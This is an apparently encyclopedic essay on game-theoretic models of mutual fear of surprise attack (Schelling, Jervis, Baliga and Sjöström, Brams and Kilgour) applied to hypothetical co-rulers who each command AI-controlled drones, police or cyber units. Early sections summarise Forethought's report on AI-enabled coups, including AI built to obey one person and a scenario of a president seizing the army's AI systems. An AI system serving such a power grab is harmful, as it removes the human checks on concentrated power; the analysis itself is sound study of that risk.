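# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack among rulers who each command AI-controlled force

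## Rulers who share power and each control an armed force

A reciprocal fear of surprise attack exists when armed parties all prefer peace, but each may strike first because it suspects that another is about to. The phrase comes from *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958) by the American economist Thomas Schelling, who had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. The same fear could arise inside one government if several people ruled it together and each had his own army.

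Suppose three co-rulers, A, B and C, hold supreme power in a country together, and none of them can command the others. A commands the armed drones and ground robots around the capital. B commands an automated police force. C commands cyber units that can shut down power stations, communications and perhaps A's drones. All three forces are AI-controlled, meaning that AI systems operate them with few or no human soldiers, and each system obeys one ruler. All three rulers live well under the arrangement and would be content for it to last. One night B's police robots leave their depots for what B says is an exercise. A cannot check this, and if B is lying, A may have only minutes to act.

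Ruler A has no one to appeal to, whereas a minister who fears a rival minister can go to the prime minister or the courts. If a judge ruled against B, only A and C would have the means to enforce the ruling, and both are parties to the quarrel. A written pact among the three would have the same weakness. Political scientists call this a commitment problem because the parties cannot bind themselves to a deal they would later gain by breaking.

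In *Leviathan*, the seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes described life without an enforcer. He started from the premise that people are roughly equal, because even the weakest man can kill the strongest, "either by secret machination or by confederacy with others". He named three causes of quarrel, which *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström 2011) takes as the starting point for a game-theoretic study. Competition makes men attack for gain, glory makes them attack for reputation, and diffidence, which in Hobbes's English meant distrust, makes them attack for safety. Of the three, diffidence threatens A, B and C. Hobbes argued that some people enjoy conquest and carry it further than their security requires. Others would be "glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they could not survive for long by defence alone, so they attack too, even though they want nothing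 their neighbours have.

In the extract *From the “Leviathan”*, Hobbes gives civil war as an example of life with no common power to fear. His remedy was a sovereign strong enough to frighten everyone, but co-rulers cannot use it because together they are the sovereign.

### Ruling without soldiers and officials

Until now a ruler's force has consisted of other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, notes that "even dictators rely on others" to staff the army, the government and the economy. Soldiers can refuse orders, and the report counts their reluctance to obey illegal or unethical ones among history's crucial checks on power. A ruler who wants to strike a colleague today has to win over officers, any of whom may refuse or warn the colleague.

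Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. Autonomous weapons and robots could replace soldiers, AI systems could do the work of officials, and their makers could build all of these to obey one person. Someone who took power with human allies could then replace even the closest of them.

This claim is about future systems. In April 2025 Forethought said that the danger depended on AI far more capable than any that then existed, and that this route also required armies and governments to deploy it. It did not expect such AI to obey one person by default, because there would be pressure to build systems that follow the law. It worried that this pressure might fail if a head of state insisted, if designers could not settle what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, or if a war hurried everyone. The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that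 an army would accept weapons that answer to a single person. The report supports this assumption with reasoning about incentives and invented scenarios, but no actual case.

Forethought was concerned with one person or a small group seizing a state, and wrote little about what members of the group might then do to each other. One of its suggested remedies is to have different autonomous weapons report to different people, so that nobody commands enough of them for a coup. Junior officers would each control a small group of weapons and stay inside a chain of command. If the chain of command disappeared but the weapons remained divided, the officers would be in something like the position of A, B and C, though the report does not include this inference.

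### What a ruler stands to gain or lose

If we consider only A and B, there are four possible outcomes, each with a value to A. The value is V if both hold back (mutual restraint), F if A alone strikes first, W if both strike at once, and S if B strikes while A holds back. Each value covers everything A cares about, including his office, his life and the state of the country afterwards, averaged over the ways luck could go. F is less than the value of victory because a first strike can fail. S is more than the value of certain death if A has some chance of surviving and hitting back.

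Moving first in a fight is an advantage when F > W > S. Co-rulers who fear each other but do not covet each other's share prefer V to all three. How much fear it takes to outweigh that preference depends on the gaps between the payoffs.

Real planners have made rankings of this kind, and made mistakes in them. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) quotes part of a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built a line to Seistan, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage (F). If Russia alone built one, Britain would be much worse off (S). If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing (W). The memorandum favoured building. It left out the case in which neither country built (V), an omission that Jervis said strongly biased the analysis.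 Without V, building leads to F or W and waiting leads only to S, so the comparison was bound to favour building.

The letters also distinguish two reasons for striking. A ruler has a predatory motive when F exceeds V, because he would then attack even a rival he knew to be harmless. One of Forethought's invented scenarios fits this motive. In it, a president whose legislature opposes him uses superior cyber capabilities to take over the army's AI systems and impose martial law, although nobody was about to attack him.

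The preemptive motive is the gap between W and S, the loss a ruler avoids by fighting from the first moment when the other side is going to attack anyway. Germany in 1914 is the usual example. Its war plan, as Baliga and Sjöström recount it, required Germany to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could finish mobilising. When Russia mobilised, Germany attacked France, despite Russian assurances that the measure was not directed against Germany. The example is slightly imperfect because Germany attacked a different country from the one that had mobilised, but the danger of acting too late drove the plan.

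A preventive attacker expects his rival to grow stronger and would rather fight before that happens, although he expects no attack now. Thucydides has Corinthian envoys reproach the Spartans for waiting to face the Athenians until "their strength is greater", in a speech that Baliga and Sjöström also quote. Among co-rulers, C might learn that A's drone factory will double its output by spring, and attack A in winter although A has no plan against him. Four payoffs that describe one night cannot represent this choice, because C is comparing a fight now with his position next year.

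Motives are hard to infer from events. Baliga and Sjöström ask whether Gustavus Adolphus of Sweden entered the Thirty Years War to defend Protestantism, out of fear of the Habsburgs, or to seize the customs revenues of the Baltic, and they suspect he had all three motives. The motive still matters because proof that B is peaceful would calm A if A might attack out of fear, but encourage A if it wants to attack for gain.

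### From Hobbes to the Cold War

Rousseau restated the argument in the eighteenth century, in a passage that Jervis later made familiar to political scientists. He wrote that men who have no guarantee against war are anxious to begin it when it suits them, so that they strike before a neighbour who would otherwise strike first. He described many offensive wars as "in the nature of unjust precautions".

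Schelling wanted to know whether an explicit model with two rational players could produce this result. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history that draws on an interview with Schelling, traces his attempt step by step. His 1958 paper for the RAND Corporation, an American defence think tank, opens with a householder who comes downstairs at night with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other expects him to. Schelling then considered two superpowers that prefer peace even to a successful surprise attack but would rather strike first than second.

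In his first model, Schelling gave each side some probability of attacking against its better judgment and calculated what the other should do. If both probabilities were below a critical level, neither side chose to strike; if either was above it, both did. He described the outcome as "either joint attack or no attack". He had expected small fears to feed on each other until they became large, but the model showed no such gradual increase.

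Schelling built a second model around warning systems. A sensitive radar rarely misses a real bomber but sometimes mistakes a seagull for one, so a side that relies on it may attack by mistake. Each side keeps adjusting its own probability of a mistaken attack to the probability it sees on the other side. Whether these probabilities settle down depends on the product of the two sides' responses. In a hypothetical example where each side raises its probability by half of any rise in the other's, the product is one quarter. A shock that adds one percentage point to one side's probability then sets off smaller and smaller increases on both sides, and the first side's probability ends up 1 ÷ (1 − ¼), or about 1.33, points higher. If each side instead raised its probability by more than the other's rise, the increases would not die out. Wilson argues that Schelling took this idea of stability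 from the Keynesian models of national income on which he had trained, and that game theory contributed little to it.

Twenty years later Jervis put the subject in the form most students of international relations know. He took from Rousseau the story of hunters who can trap a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a rabbit. Every hunter prefers the stag, but one may still leave because the others might misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist a rabbit, or fear that another member of the group is unreliable. The last possibility is awkward for A, B and C, because A may trust both colleagues and still worry that B does not trust C. Jervis added what he called the security dilemma, in which many of the means by which a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar his windows without endangering his neighbours,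 but a navy that a state builds to protect its trade can also raid its neighbours' coasts.

Jervis thought that a surprise attack seldom destroys a state. "People are easy to kill", he wrote, but countries are not. A state that can survive an attack can wait to see what the other side does. If that reasoning carries over, co-rulers have much less of this security, because a colleague can kill any one of them quickly. A ruler's AI-controlled force might keep fighting after his death, but that would do him little good.

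Applying this theory to rulers who share power within one country needs defending. Schelling had two nuclear powers in mind, Jervis wrote about states, and the players in Baliga and Sjöström's model are the leaders of two different countries.

### Published work on rulers who share power

No published paper appears to apply these models to co-rulers with AI-controlled force. The nearest formal work is *The Instability of Power Sharing* (Brams and Kilgour, 2007), which studies two partners, in a company or a country, who have agreed on how to divide power. Either may "fire" at the other. If the shot succeeds, the shooter eliminates the other partner and takes everything. If it fails, the other partner fires back, and if both survive, the agreed division stands. Elimination means losing any share in power, not necessarily dying.

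Suppose two partners have equal shares, and one has a 20% chance of eliminating the other when he fires, while the other has a 60% chance. A partner who survives a shot fires back, and if both survive they keep their shares. If the weaker partner fires first, he can expect 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.36 of the total, which is less than the half he already has, so he would rather share. The stronger partner can expect 0.76 by firing first, so he would rather fire. The weaker partner can work this out, and because he can expect only 0.24 if he waits for the shot, he tries to fire first.

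Brams and Kilgour proved that, whatever the partners' shares and chances of success, at least one partner always gains by firing first, which gives the other reason to fire before he does. Simply repeating the game does not help. When one partner fires and the other answers, the total to be divided stays the same, so a fight that leaves one partner worse off must leave the other better off.

This makes the result less relevant to A, B and C than it looks. In terms of V and F, at least one partner always has a predatory motive, and fear only leads the other to attack too. The model doesn't cover co-rulers who would all lose by a fight unless fighting destroys something. Brams and Kilgour add such damage in the last version of their model, where restraint can hold if the damage is heavy enough and the partners' chances of eliminating each other are low enough. With equal shares, restraint always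 fails once either partner has a better than even chance of eliminating the other. They illustrate the argument with the civil wars in Lebanon and Yugoslavia but do not test it on them.

There is also research on actual rulers with human armies. Roessler (2011), in *The Enemy Within*, studied African regimes in which several factions jointly controlled the state's coercive apparatus. No faction could be sure that the others would not use their share of it to usurp power, so rulers moved to eliminate their rivals. They were significantly more likely to exclude the allies who had helped them to power than other groups in the government. In the three years after such a purge, the former allies and their ethnic kin were sixteen times more likely to rebel than while they were at the top of the regime. Rulers purged them despite this risk, which suggests how seriously they took the danger from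 inside. The figures don't measure how often the purged allies had been plotting.

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), in a notice of Roessler's later book, describes the mechanism much as Jervis does. Members of a ruling coalition place confidants in the security services to protect themselves against a coup, but the other members see these appointments as a threat and so have a reason to strike first. Each of those rulers had to find people he could trust and appoint them to posts where his colleagues could notice them.

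## When striking first pays if every ruler's payoffs are known

Suppose that A and B know each other's four payoffs as well as their own. We can leave C out for now. A and B each choose once, at the same time, and neither can change his choice after seeing the other's. A's payoffs fit in a small table.

| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | V | S |
| A strikes | F | W |

B's table is the same with the names exchanged. A picks the row but not the column, so what he should do depends on two comparisons. He compares V with F if B holds back, and S with W if B strikes.

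### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and chicken

Let V = 10, F = 8, W = 4 and S = 0 for both rulers. The units are arbitrary, and only the gaps between the payoffs matter. W lies halfway between F and S, as it would if two simultaneous attacks gave each ruler an even chance of landing the first blow. A does best to hold back if B holds back (10 against 8) and to strike if B strikes (4 against 0), so the game is a stag hunt.

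Mutual restraint and mutual attack are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither ruler gains by changing course alone. A and B would much rather have restraint at 10 each than a fight at 4 each, but the payoffs alone do not rule out the fight.

If F rises to 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, A should strike whatever he expects of B, because he gets 12 instead of 10 if B holds back and 4 instead of 0 if B strikes. B reasons the same way, so both get 4 when they could have had 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) tells the story that gave this game its name. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers terms under which each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both kept silent than if both confessed. Fear plays no part in the result, since A would attack at once even if he had a perfect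 guarantee that B would never attack.

The game becomes Chicken when open war is worse for a ruler than giving way. Suppose that war would wreck the capital and probably kill both rulers, while a ruler who gives way can expect a comfortable exile. W might then be 0 and S might be 4, with V at 10 and F at 12. A would like to strike a passive B, but if he expects B to strike, he does better to give way. The name comes from the contest in which a driver should go straight if the other swerves and swerve if the other goes straight. Fear of attack restrains A here, because with these numbers he gains by striking only if he puts the chance that B will attack below one in three.

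| Game | Order of payoffs | Example (V, F, W, S) | Best reply if B holds back | Best reply if B strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | V > F > W > S | 10, 8, 4, 0 | Hold back | Strike |
| Prisoner's dilemma | F > V > W > S | 10, 12, 4, 0 | Strike | Strike |
| Chicken | F > V > S > W | 10, 12, 0, 4 | Strike | Hold back |

(If V exceeds F and S exceeds W, holding back is best in either case and there is no problem to discuss.)

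Co-rulers are probably not playing Chicken, which requires that the loser survive in tolerable comfort. A man who has just seized power has good reason to kill his former colleagues, so S is probably very low for a co-ruler, lower than for a state that can lose a province and carry on. Which of the other two games they play depends on how much each ruler covets the others' share. According to Wilson, many American defence intellectuals took the nuclear standoff to be a prisoner's dilemma, which would have made nuclear war all but inevitable. Schelling did not believe it was. Below, as in his models, V exceeds F unless stated otherwise.

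### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will strike. If A holds back he gets V when B is peaceful and S when B is not, so on average he can expect

(1 − p) × V + p × S.

If he strikes he can expect

(1 − p) × F + p × W.

Striking is better when p × (W − S) is greater than (1 − p) × (V − F). Solving for p gives the break-even probability, the chance of an attack by B above which it pays A to strike first:

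(V − F) ÷ ((V − F) + (W − S)).

With the payoffs 10, 8, 4 and 0, this is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one third.

| Chance that B strikes | A's average payoff if he holds back | A's average payoff if he strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 8 | 7.2 |
| 33⅓% | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 40% | 6 | 6.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 6 |

In the 40% row, A thinks B will probably hold back, and A prefers peace to a successful attack. He strikes anyway, and this is not a mistake.

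Each difference in the formula is A's loss from one kind of mistake. He loses V − F by attacking a ruler who would have left him alone, and W − S by waiting when the other ruler was going to attack. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes these losses in almost the same words, as the costs of erroneously attacking and of erroneously failing to attack. A should strike when the odds of an attack exceed the ratio of the first loss to the second. That ratio is 1 to 2 here, so he should strike if the probability of an attack is above one third.

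If A has no idea what B will do, he might treat the two possibilities as equally likely. By the test in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, striking is then the better choice if F + W exceeds V + S. Here it does, by 12 to 10, and game theorists call striking the risk-dominant choice. In the same article's example, two hunters get 4 each for a stag, 3 for a hare and 0 for waiting at the stag's trail alone, so their break-even probability is only one quarter. A more cautious rule is to pick the choice whose worst outcome is least bad. It would have A strike in every stag hunt, since S is always the worst payoff. According to the encyclopedia, this caution makes sense against an opponent who wants you to lose, which a fellow hunter doesn't.

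Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, published an early version of the break-even probability in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He called it the "critical risk" and thought it among the most important things that a choice of weapons could change. His formula is (V − F) ÷ (V − S). He gave striking the same payoff whatever the other side was about to do, which amounts to setting W equal to F. With V = 10, F = 8 and S = 0, his critical risk is 20% rather than a third. Ellsberg's figure is right if A can be sure of landing his blow before B's, because striking is then worth 8 to A even if B was about to attack. If the two blows might cross, W is lower, and A can tolerate a higher probability of attack before striking pays.

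Ellsberg applied the idea to a plan to station American missiles in Europe on fixed, unprotected sites. Soviet missiles and bombers could destroy them in a well-planned surprise attack, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union suffered in return. But they would do terrible damage if the United States fired them first. The Soviet payoff S would therefore drop sharply, the American payoff F would rise sharply, and both sides' critical risks would fall. Soviet planners would also see that the United States was more tempted to strike first, which would give them reason to raise their estimate of the chance of an American attack just as they became less able to tolerate that risk.

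The same thing could happen between co-rulers. Suppose A buys a fleet of attack drones, perhaps to feel safer, and parks it in the open within minutes of B's headquarters. A's F goes from 8 to 9, because his surprise attack is now more likely to succeed, and B's S goes from 0 to −6, because B would lose more if A surprised him. With the other payoffs unchanged, A's break-even probability falls from one third to one fifth, and B's to one sixth.

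Peace can also lose value for reasons that have nothing to do with weapons. Ellsberg's examples were setbacks abroad, failing alliances and uprisings at home. If A is losing influence among his colleagues and V falls from 10 to 9, his break-even probability drops to one fifth, although B has done nothing. A more destructive fight raises the break-even probability, provided that it does not also make a surprise attack worse for the victim. If V stays at 10 and W falls from 4 to 2, the break-even probability rises to one half, because a ruler then gains less by attacking when the other ruler also attacks.

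Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, use the modern literature's standard form for the payoffs. Peace is worth 1 and a fight that both sides start is worth 0. A lone attacker gets g, the first-strike advantage, and his victim gets −l, where l is the second-strike disadvantage. They note that the underlying problem is sometimes called Schelling's dilemma. The running example takes this form if we subtract 4 from each payoff and divide by 6. Peace becomes 1, a first strike ⅔, a fight 0 and a suffered surprise −⅔. The break-even probability is still one third, because it depends only on the ratio of the two gaps.

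### Can fear grow out of nothing?

The formula gives A's best choice when A sees a one-in-three chance that B will attack, but it doesn't explain how A could come to fear this. A and B both know that both prefer peace. Could they still frighten each other into war just by reasoning about each other's reasoning, like Schelling's householder and burglar?

Schelling saw that partners can face this danger too. Two business partners who are each a little tempted to run off with the joint assets, and who each suspect that the other suspects them, have the same payoffs as the armed men on the stairs. So do gangsters when the police are closing in. The gang may kill a member to stop him from talking, and a member who expects this may talk to save himself. Co-rulers are more like these partners than like two superpowers, so Schelling's argument fits them better than its Cold War setting suggests.

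His first attempt was to add up the fears. Let P₁ be the probability that the other man really prefers to attack, P₂ the probability that he thinks I really prefer to attack, P₃ the probability that he thinks I think he does, and so on. If any one of these is enough to make him attack, the overall probability of an attack is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂)(1 − P₃) …

Schelling objected that no rule generates the series, so each term is a separate guess. Suppose P₁ is 5%. If every later term is also 5%, the total passes one third at the eighth term and approaches 100%. If each term is half the one before, the total never reaches 10%. In the running example, A would strike in the first case and hold back in the second, so its decision would depend on guesses about the sixth or seventh step of B's reasoning that nobody could defend. Schelling gave up the series and looked for a model in which each player's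 expectations depend on the other's.

### A known chance of an irrational attack

In Schelling's next attempt, each player has a fixed probability P of attacking against his better judgment. Schelling didn't specify the cause, which could be irrationality, a secret preference for war, or an accidental launch. Both players know both probabilities, so that the analysis can start with one known source of danger and examine whether the players' reasoning adds to it. Schelling also assumed that if both players can see that joint restraint is the best outcome for both, they will choose it.

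The payoffs are 1 for peace, h for a lone attacker, −h for his victim and 0 if both attack. In Schelling's example, h is 0.5. A player who chooses to attack always does, but one who chooses restraint still attacks by accident with probability P, which changes the expected payoff of each choice.

| Payoff to A | No accidents | P = 0.2 for each | P = 0.8 for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose restraint | 1 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
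| Only A chooses to attack | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both choose to attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B chooses to attack | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

The figure 0.64 is the chance that neither ruler has an accident, 0.8 × 0.8, multiplied by the value of peace. The cases in which only one has an accident cancel out, because A is as likely to be the attacker as the victim. If A chooses to attack while B chooses restraint, A catches B unprepared four times in five, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. One time in five, B also attacks, by accident, and the even fight that follows is worth 0.

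With P at 0.2, restraint is still better for A than attacking a restrained B (0.64 against 0.4). The danger has made life worse, but neither player can improve matters by shooting. With P at 0.8 the order flips. Attacking is worth 0.1 and restraint 0.04, the game has turned into a prisoner's dilemma, and both players attack and get 0. In general, restraint is worth (1 − P)² and attacking a restrained opponent is worth (1 − P) × h, so restraint holds only if

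P < 1 − h.

This limit is the break-even probability again, since the general formula reduces to 1 − h when V = 1, F = h, W = 0 and S = −h. It is one half in Schelling's example and one third in the running example, where h = ⅔.

Joint restraint can fail when one ruler is more likely than the other to attack irrationally. Let A have a 20% chance of an irrational attack and B an 80% chance. If both choose restraint, A can expect −0.14 and B can expect 0.46. B is content with this, but A does better to attack. B foresees that and attacks too, so his own unreliability loses him the 0.46. Schelling added a milder case in a footnote, with B at 60% and A still at 20%. Joint restraint would be worth 0.12 to A, but attacking a restrained B would be worth 0.2, so A chooses to attack. B foresees this and attacks too, and both get 0, which leaves A worse off than if he had been unable to act on his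 own best judgment.

The collapse is also sudden. Suppose A's chance stays at 20% while B's rises slowly from zero. As B's chance approaches 50%, A's value from joint restraint falls from 0.9 to 0.25, and B's value falls from 0.7 to 0.55. At 50% A switches to attack, and both values drop to zero at once. If the larger of the two chances is over the limit, the smaller one has no effect on the decision.

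Schelling also let the players move in turn, because he thought each turn might represent one more round of "he thinks I think". On his last turn, a player considers the chance that his opponent will attack irrationally after that. On the turn before, he considers the opponent's two remaining chances, and so on back to the start. If a player attacks irrationally with probability P on each of n turns, the total chance is 1 − (1 − P)ⁿ. With a 5% chance per turn and a limit of one half, a player can tolerate thirteen of the opponent's turns (49%) but not fourteen (51%). Whoever has the first turn attacks at once if the total is over the limit, and nobody ever chooses to attack if it is under. A longer game is more dangerous only because it gives the opponent more chances to attack irrationally. Fear of his fear adds no danger, and changing the number of turns while keeping the total chance fixed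 does not change the outcome.

Fears do not reinforce each other among calculating rulers who know each other's payoffs. If the basic chance of an attack is enough to make one of them strike, that ruler will strike without also suspecting that the other is afraid. If it is not enough, both can see that, and neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear.

How much this should reassure A and B depends on both of Schelling's assumptions. The first is that the chances are common knowledge, but a ruler can rarely see how likely a colleague is to attack him, let alone know that the colleague knows the ruler's own chance of attacking. The second is that the players settle on the outcome that both like best. Schelling admitted that this was questionable when peace is only slightly better than a successful surprise attack, since someone may then attack just to be on the safe side. In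 the table, even with P at 0.2, a player who for any reason thinks the other will choose attack expects −0.4 from restraint and 0 from attacking. If both panicked, each would therefore be right to attack, and Schelling rules this out by assumption.

A known risk of accidental attack also lowers the suspicion of deliberate attack that a ruler will tolerate before striking first. In the running example, A strikes when the total chance of an attack by B passes one third. If B's forces have a 20% chance of attacking by accident, the total reaches one third when A sees a one in six chance that B will otherwise attack on purpose (0.2 + 0.8 × ⅙ = ⅓). Without the accident risk, A would tolerate a one in three chance of deliberate attack.

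### When surprise may fail

In the model so far, a lone attacker always catches his victim unprepared. In the same footnote, Schelling supposed instead that surprise succeeds only with probability Q, and that a failed surprise leads to an even fight worth 0. The value of attacking first then falls from h to Qh, the victim's loss shrinks in the same proportion, and restraint holds if P is below 1 − Qh.

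This gives restraint a chance even between rulers who would rather win than have peace. Let h be 1.5, so that a successful surprise is worth 1.5 times as much as peace. If surprise always works, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both rulers attack. If it works 40% of the time, an attack is worth 0.6, compared with 1 for peace, and restraint survives any known chance of irrational attack below 40%. With this h, peace is possible only if surprise fails at least one time in three. Whether a ruler has a predatory motive, in the sense of F exceeding V, therefore depends on his odds of success as well as his ambition.

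In the running example, if a strike had an even chance of achieving surprise, the break-even probability would double from one third to two thirds. Schelling concluded that a player can even gain from reducing his own ability to achieve surprise, because he then cannot be tempted to strike and the other player has less to fear.

### Nervous men and false alarms

Schelling found two ways for fears to multiply. One is to drop the assumption that people calculate. If the householder and the burglar both shoot from nerves, and each gets more nervous the more likely he thinks the other is to shoot, then each man's nervousness feeds the other's. The probability of a shot rises on both sides although neither has decided anything. Schelling was not satisfied with this, because it made the theory "physiological rather than intellectual". He thought a rational player picks the better action rather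 than deciding to attack with slightly greater probability.

A group can behave like a nervous person even if every member is calm. Schelling imagined a government whose members vote on whether to attack and have different thresholds for doing so. As the enemy becomes more likely to attack, more members favour attacking first, and because a few may be absent by chance on the day, the probability of a majority for war rises smoothly. This applies to a co-ruler who leaves the decision to a divided war council, but not to one who decides alone.

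Schelling noticed that a different kind of doubt would calm both sides. The burglar's ammunition may be wet, or he may have forgotten to load his gun. If the householder knows this might be so, and the burglar knows that he knows, both have less reason to shoot. By the same reasoning, A would be less quick to strike if there were a known chance that B's robots would fail to move when B ordered an attack.

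The other way fears can multiply is through warning systems, even among people who calculate perfectly well. In the late 1950s the trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms was a practical problem. Wilson recounts that by October 1957 the commander of the American bomber force was placing up to a third of it on fifteen-minute alert. The following April the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, asked journalists to imagine American bombers approaching because of a mistaken warning while Soviet bombers took off. The two fleets would sight each other over the Arctic, and each would conclude that a real attack had begun.

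In Schelling's model, a player who grows more afraid makes his warning system more sensitive instead of launching a war, and so becomes more likely to start one by mistake.

In this invented example, the payoffs are again 10, 8, 4 and 0, and each ruler's sensors have two settings. The cautious setting detects 50% of real attacks and has a 1% chance of a false alarm tonight, while the sensitive setting detects 90% and has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the victim detects an attack, the fight is even and worth 4 to each ruler. If he misses it, the attacker gets 8 and he gets 0. As in Schelling's model, an attack launched on a false alarm is as likely to surprise its victim as a planned one.

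If B's sensors are on the cautious setting, switching to the sensitive setting lowers A's average payoff by 0.36 when B is peaceful and raises it by 1.62 when B attacks. So A should switch once he thinks the chance of an attack is above about 18%. Switching raises his own chance of attacking B by mistake from 1% to 10%.

Now let each ruler also have a 16% chance of attacking irrationally, a figure chosen high to keep the arithmetic visible. If both have cautious sensors, each faces a total danger of 16.8%. That is under the limit, and nobody changes anything. But suppose a scare has put both on the sensitive setting. Each now faces a danger of 24.4%, because the other's false alarms have been added to his irrational attacks, and this is enough to keep both where they are. The scare can pass and the settings will stay. Each ruler has become nearly eight percentage points more dangerous, neither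 wants anything he did not want before, and both are worse off. (Leaving aside the cases in which he attacks irrationally himself, a ruler can expect about 8.0 instead of 8.6.)

Throughout, neither ruler wants to attack on purpose, so all of the additional danger comes from mistakes. Schelling proved in general that a player with an imperfect detector who has chosen his best setting still prefers joint restraint to a deliberate strike.

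Wilson argues that Schelling got his multiplier by taking foresight out of the model. Each side adjusts to the other's present settings as if they were fixed, and is continually wrong because the other is adjusting too. This is a fair description of the model's dynamics, but it does not refute the result. Schelling also considered players who cannot see each other's settings, know only what the other's equipment can do, and must choose in advance. The settings at which the adjusting players stop are also an equilibrium for these players. In the example above, there is one equilibrium in which both sides use cautious sensors and another in which both use sensitive ones. Two rulers with full foresight could therefore be stuck with sensitive sensors, each correctly expecting the other to use them.

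A rival's vigilance does not always make things worse. When B makes his sensors more sensitive, he becomes more likely to attack A by mistake but also harder to surprise. If A attacks him by mistake, the result is then more often an even fight and less often a victory for A. A therefore loses more from false alarms and has a reason to make his own sensors less sensitive. In the example, this raises the threshold at which A prefers the sensitive setting from 18% to nearly 24%. Schelling noted that the effect could be strong enough to reverse the spiral, so that one side responds to the other's greater alertness by relaxing. Whether this happens depends on how many extra false alarms each improvement in detection brings.

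## When rulers cannot tell who wants to attack

Schelling's calculating rulers do not frighten each other into war, because each knows how likely the other is to attack. Co-rulers seldom know this. One ruler can count another's robots but cannot measure how much the other would enjoy ruling alone. Hobbes wrote that even if the wicked are fewer than the righteous, "because we cannot distinguish them, there is a necessity of suspecting" (quoted in Baliga and Sjöström 2024, *Causes of War*).

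Baliga and Sjöström proved in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004) that this suspicion can destroy peace between two players who almost certainly both want it. Their players are governments deciding whether to build weapons. The same game can describe two co-rulers deciding whether to strike, although some of its assumptions fit co-rulers badly.

### A private cost of aggression

A and B choose at the same moment whether to strike or hold back. Peace is worth 0 to each. A ruler who strikes loses c, which covers everything that makes him reluctant, including the expense, the danger and his conscience. If he strikes a rival who is holding back, he also gains μ (mu). If he holds back and is struck, he loses d. A's payoff is therefore μ − c if only he strikes, −c if both strike, −d if only B strikes, and 0 if neither does.

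| | B holds back | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | V = 0 | S = −d |
| A strikes | F = μ − c | W = −c |

μ is the first-strike advantage F − W, d is V − S, and c is V − W, what a ruler loses if both attack instead of keeping the peace. The running example, with payoffs of 10, 8, 4 and 0, has μ = 4, d = 10 and c = 6. Both rulers have the same μ and d and know their values, but each knows only his own c.

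If c is below μ, F exceeds V and the ruler strikes no matter what he expects his colleague to do. Baliga and Sjöström call him a dominant strategy hawk, shortened here to "hawk". If c is above d, he is a dove, who would rather be struck than fight and so never strikes. A ruler with c between μ and d is cautious. He holds back if he expects restraint and strikes if he expects an attack. Two cautious rulers who knew each other's costs would be playing a stag hunt.

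A cautious ruler's break-even probability is (c − μ) ÷ (d − μ). If the chance that his colleague will strike is p, he therefore strikes when

c < μ + p × (d − μ).

### The fear spiral

Suppose a ruler's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum of c̄. Let c̄ = 1, μ = 0.05 and d = 0.8. Then 5% of rulers are hawks, 20% are doves and 75% are cautious. A and B know these proportions.

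A first reasons that there is a 5% chance that B is a hawk and will strike. By the inequality above, that is enough to make A strike if A's own cost is below 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.75 = 0.0875. B can work this out too, so he must expect an attack from any A with a cost below 0.0875, and he now puts the probability of attack at 8.75%.

| Round of reasoning | Chance of attack the ruler has to reckon with | Share of rulers who strike |
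|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 8.75% | 11.6% |
| 4 | 11.6% | 13.7% |
| Limit | 20% | 20% |

Each round adds three quarters of what the previous round added, so the total is 5% ÷ (1 − ¾) = 20%. No time passes between rounds, because A and B can each work through the whole series in their heads.

The end point follows directly from the condition that the last ruler to strike must be indifferent. Call his cost x. Since everyone with a lower cost strikes, the chance of an attack is x ÷ c̄, and so

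x = μ + (x ÷ c̄) × (d − μ),

which gives

x = μc̄ ÷ (c̄ − (d − μ)).

With the numbers above, the chance that a ruler strikes is 0.05 ÷ 0.25 = 0.2. Three quarters of the rulers who strike are cautious ones, who would have kept the peace with a colleague they could trust. A and B would have a 90% chance of peace if only hawks struck, but the spiral lowers it to 64%.

If d rises from 0.8 to 1.1, there are no doves left, because no ruler's cost is higher than 1. Each round of reasoning now adds 1.05 times as many strikers as the previous one. The share who strike goes from 5% to 10.25% to 15.8%, and reaches 98% in the fourteenth round and 100% in the fifteenth. The formula no longer applies, because its denominator is negative. If only 1% of rulers were hawks, everyone would still strike, but it would take 27 rounds.

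Every ruler ends up worse off, even a hawk, who gets −c from the mutual fight instead of 0 from mutual restraint. Jervis attributed such spirals partly to people not understanding them, but these rulers understand theirs perfectly and still cannot escape it.

A small change in d can turn a moderate problem into a hopeless one. With 5% hawks and c̄ = 1, the share of rulers who strike depends on d as follows:

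| Loss from being struck (d) | Share who strike |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 50% |
| 1 or more | 100% |

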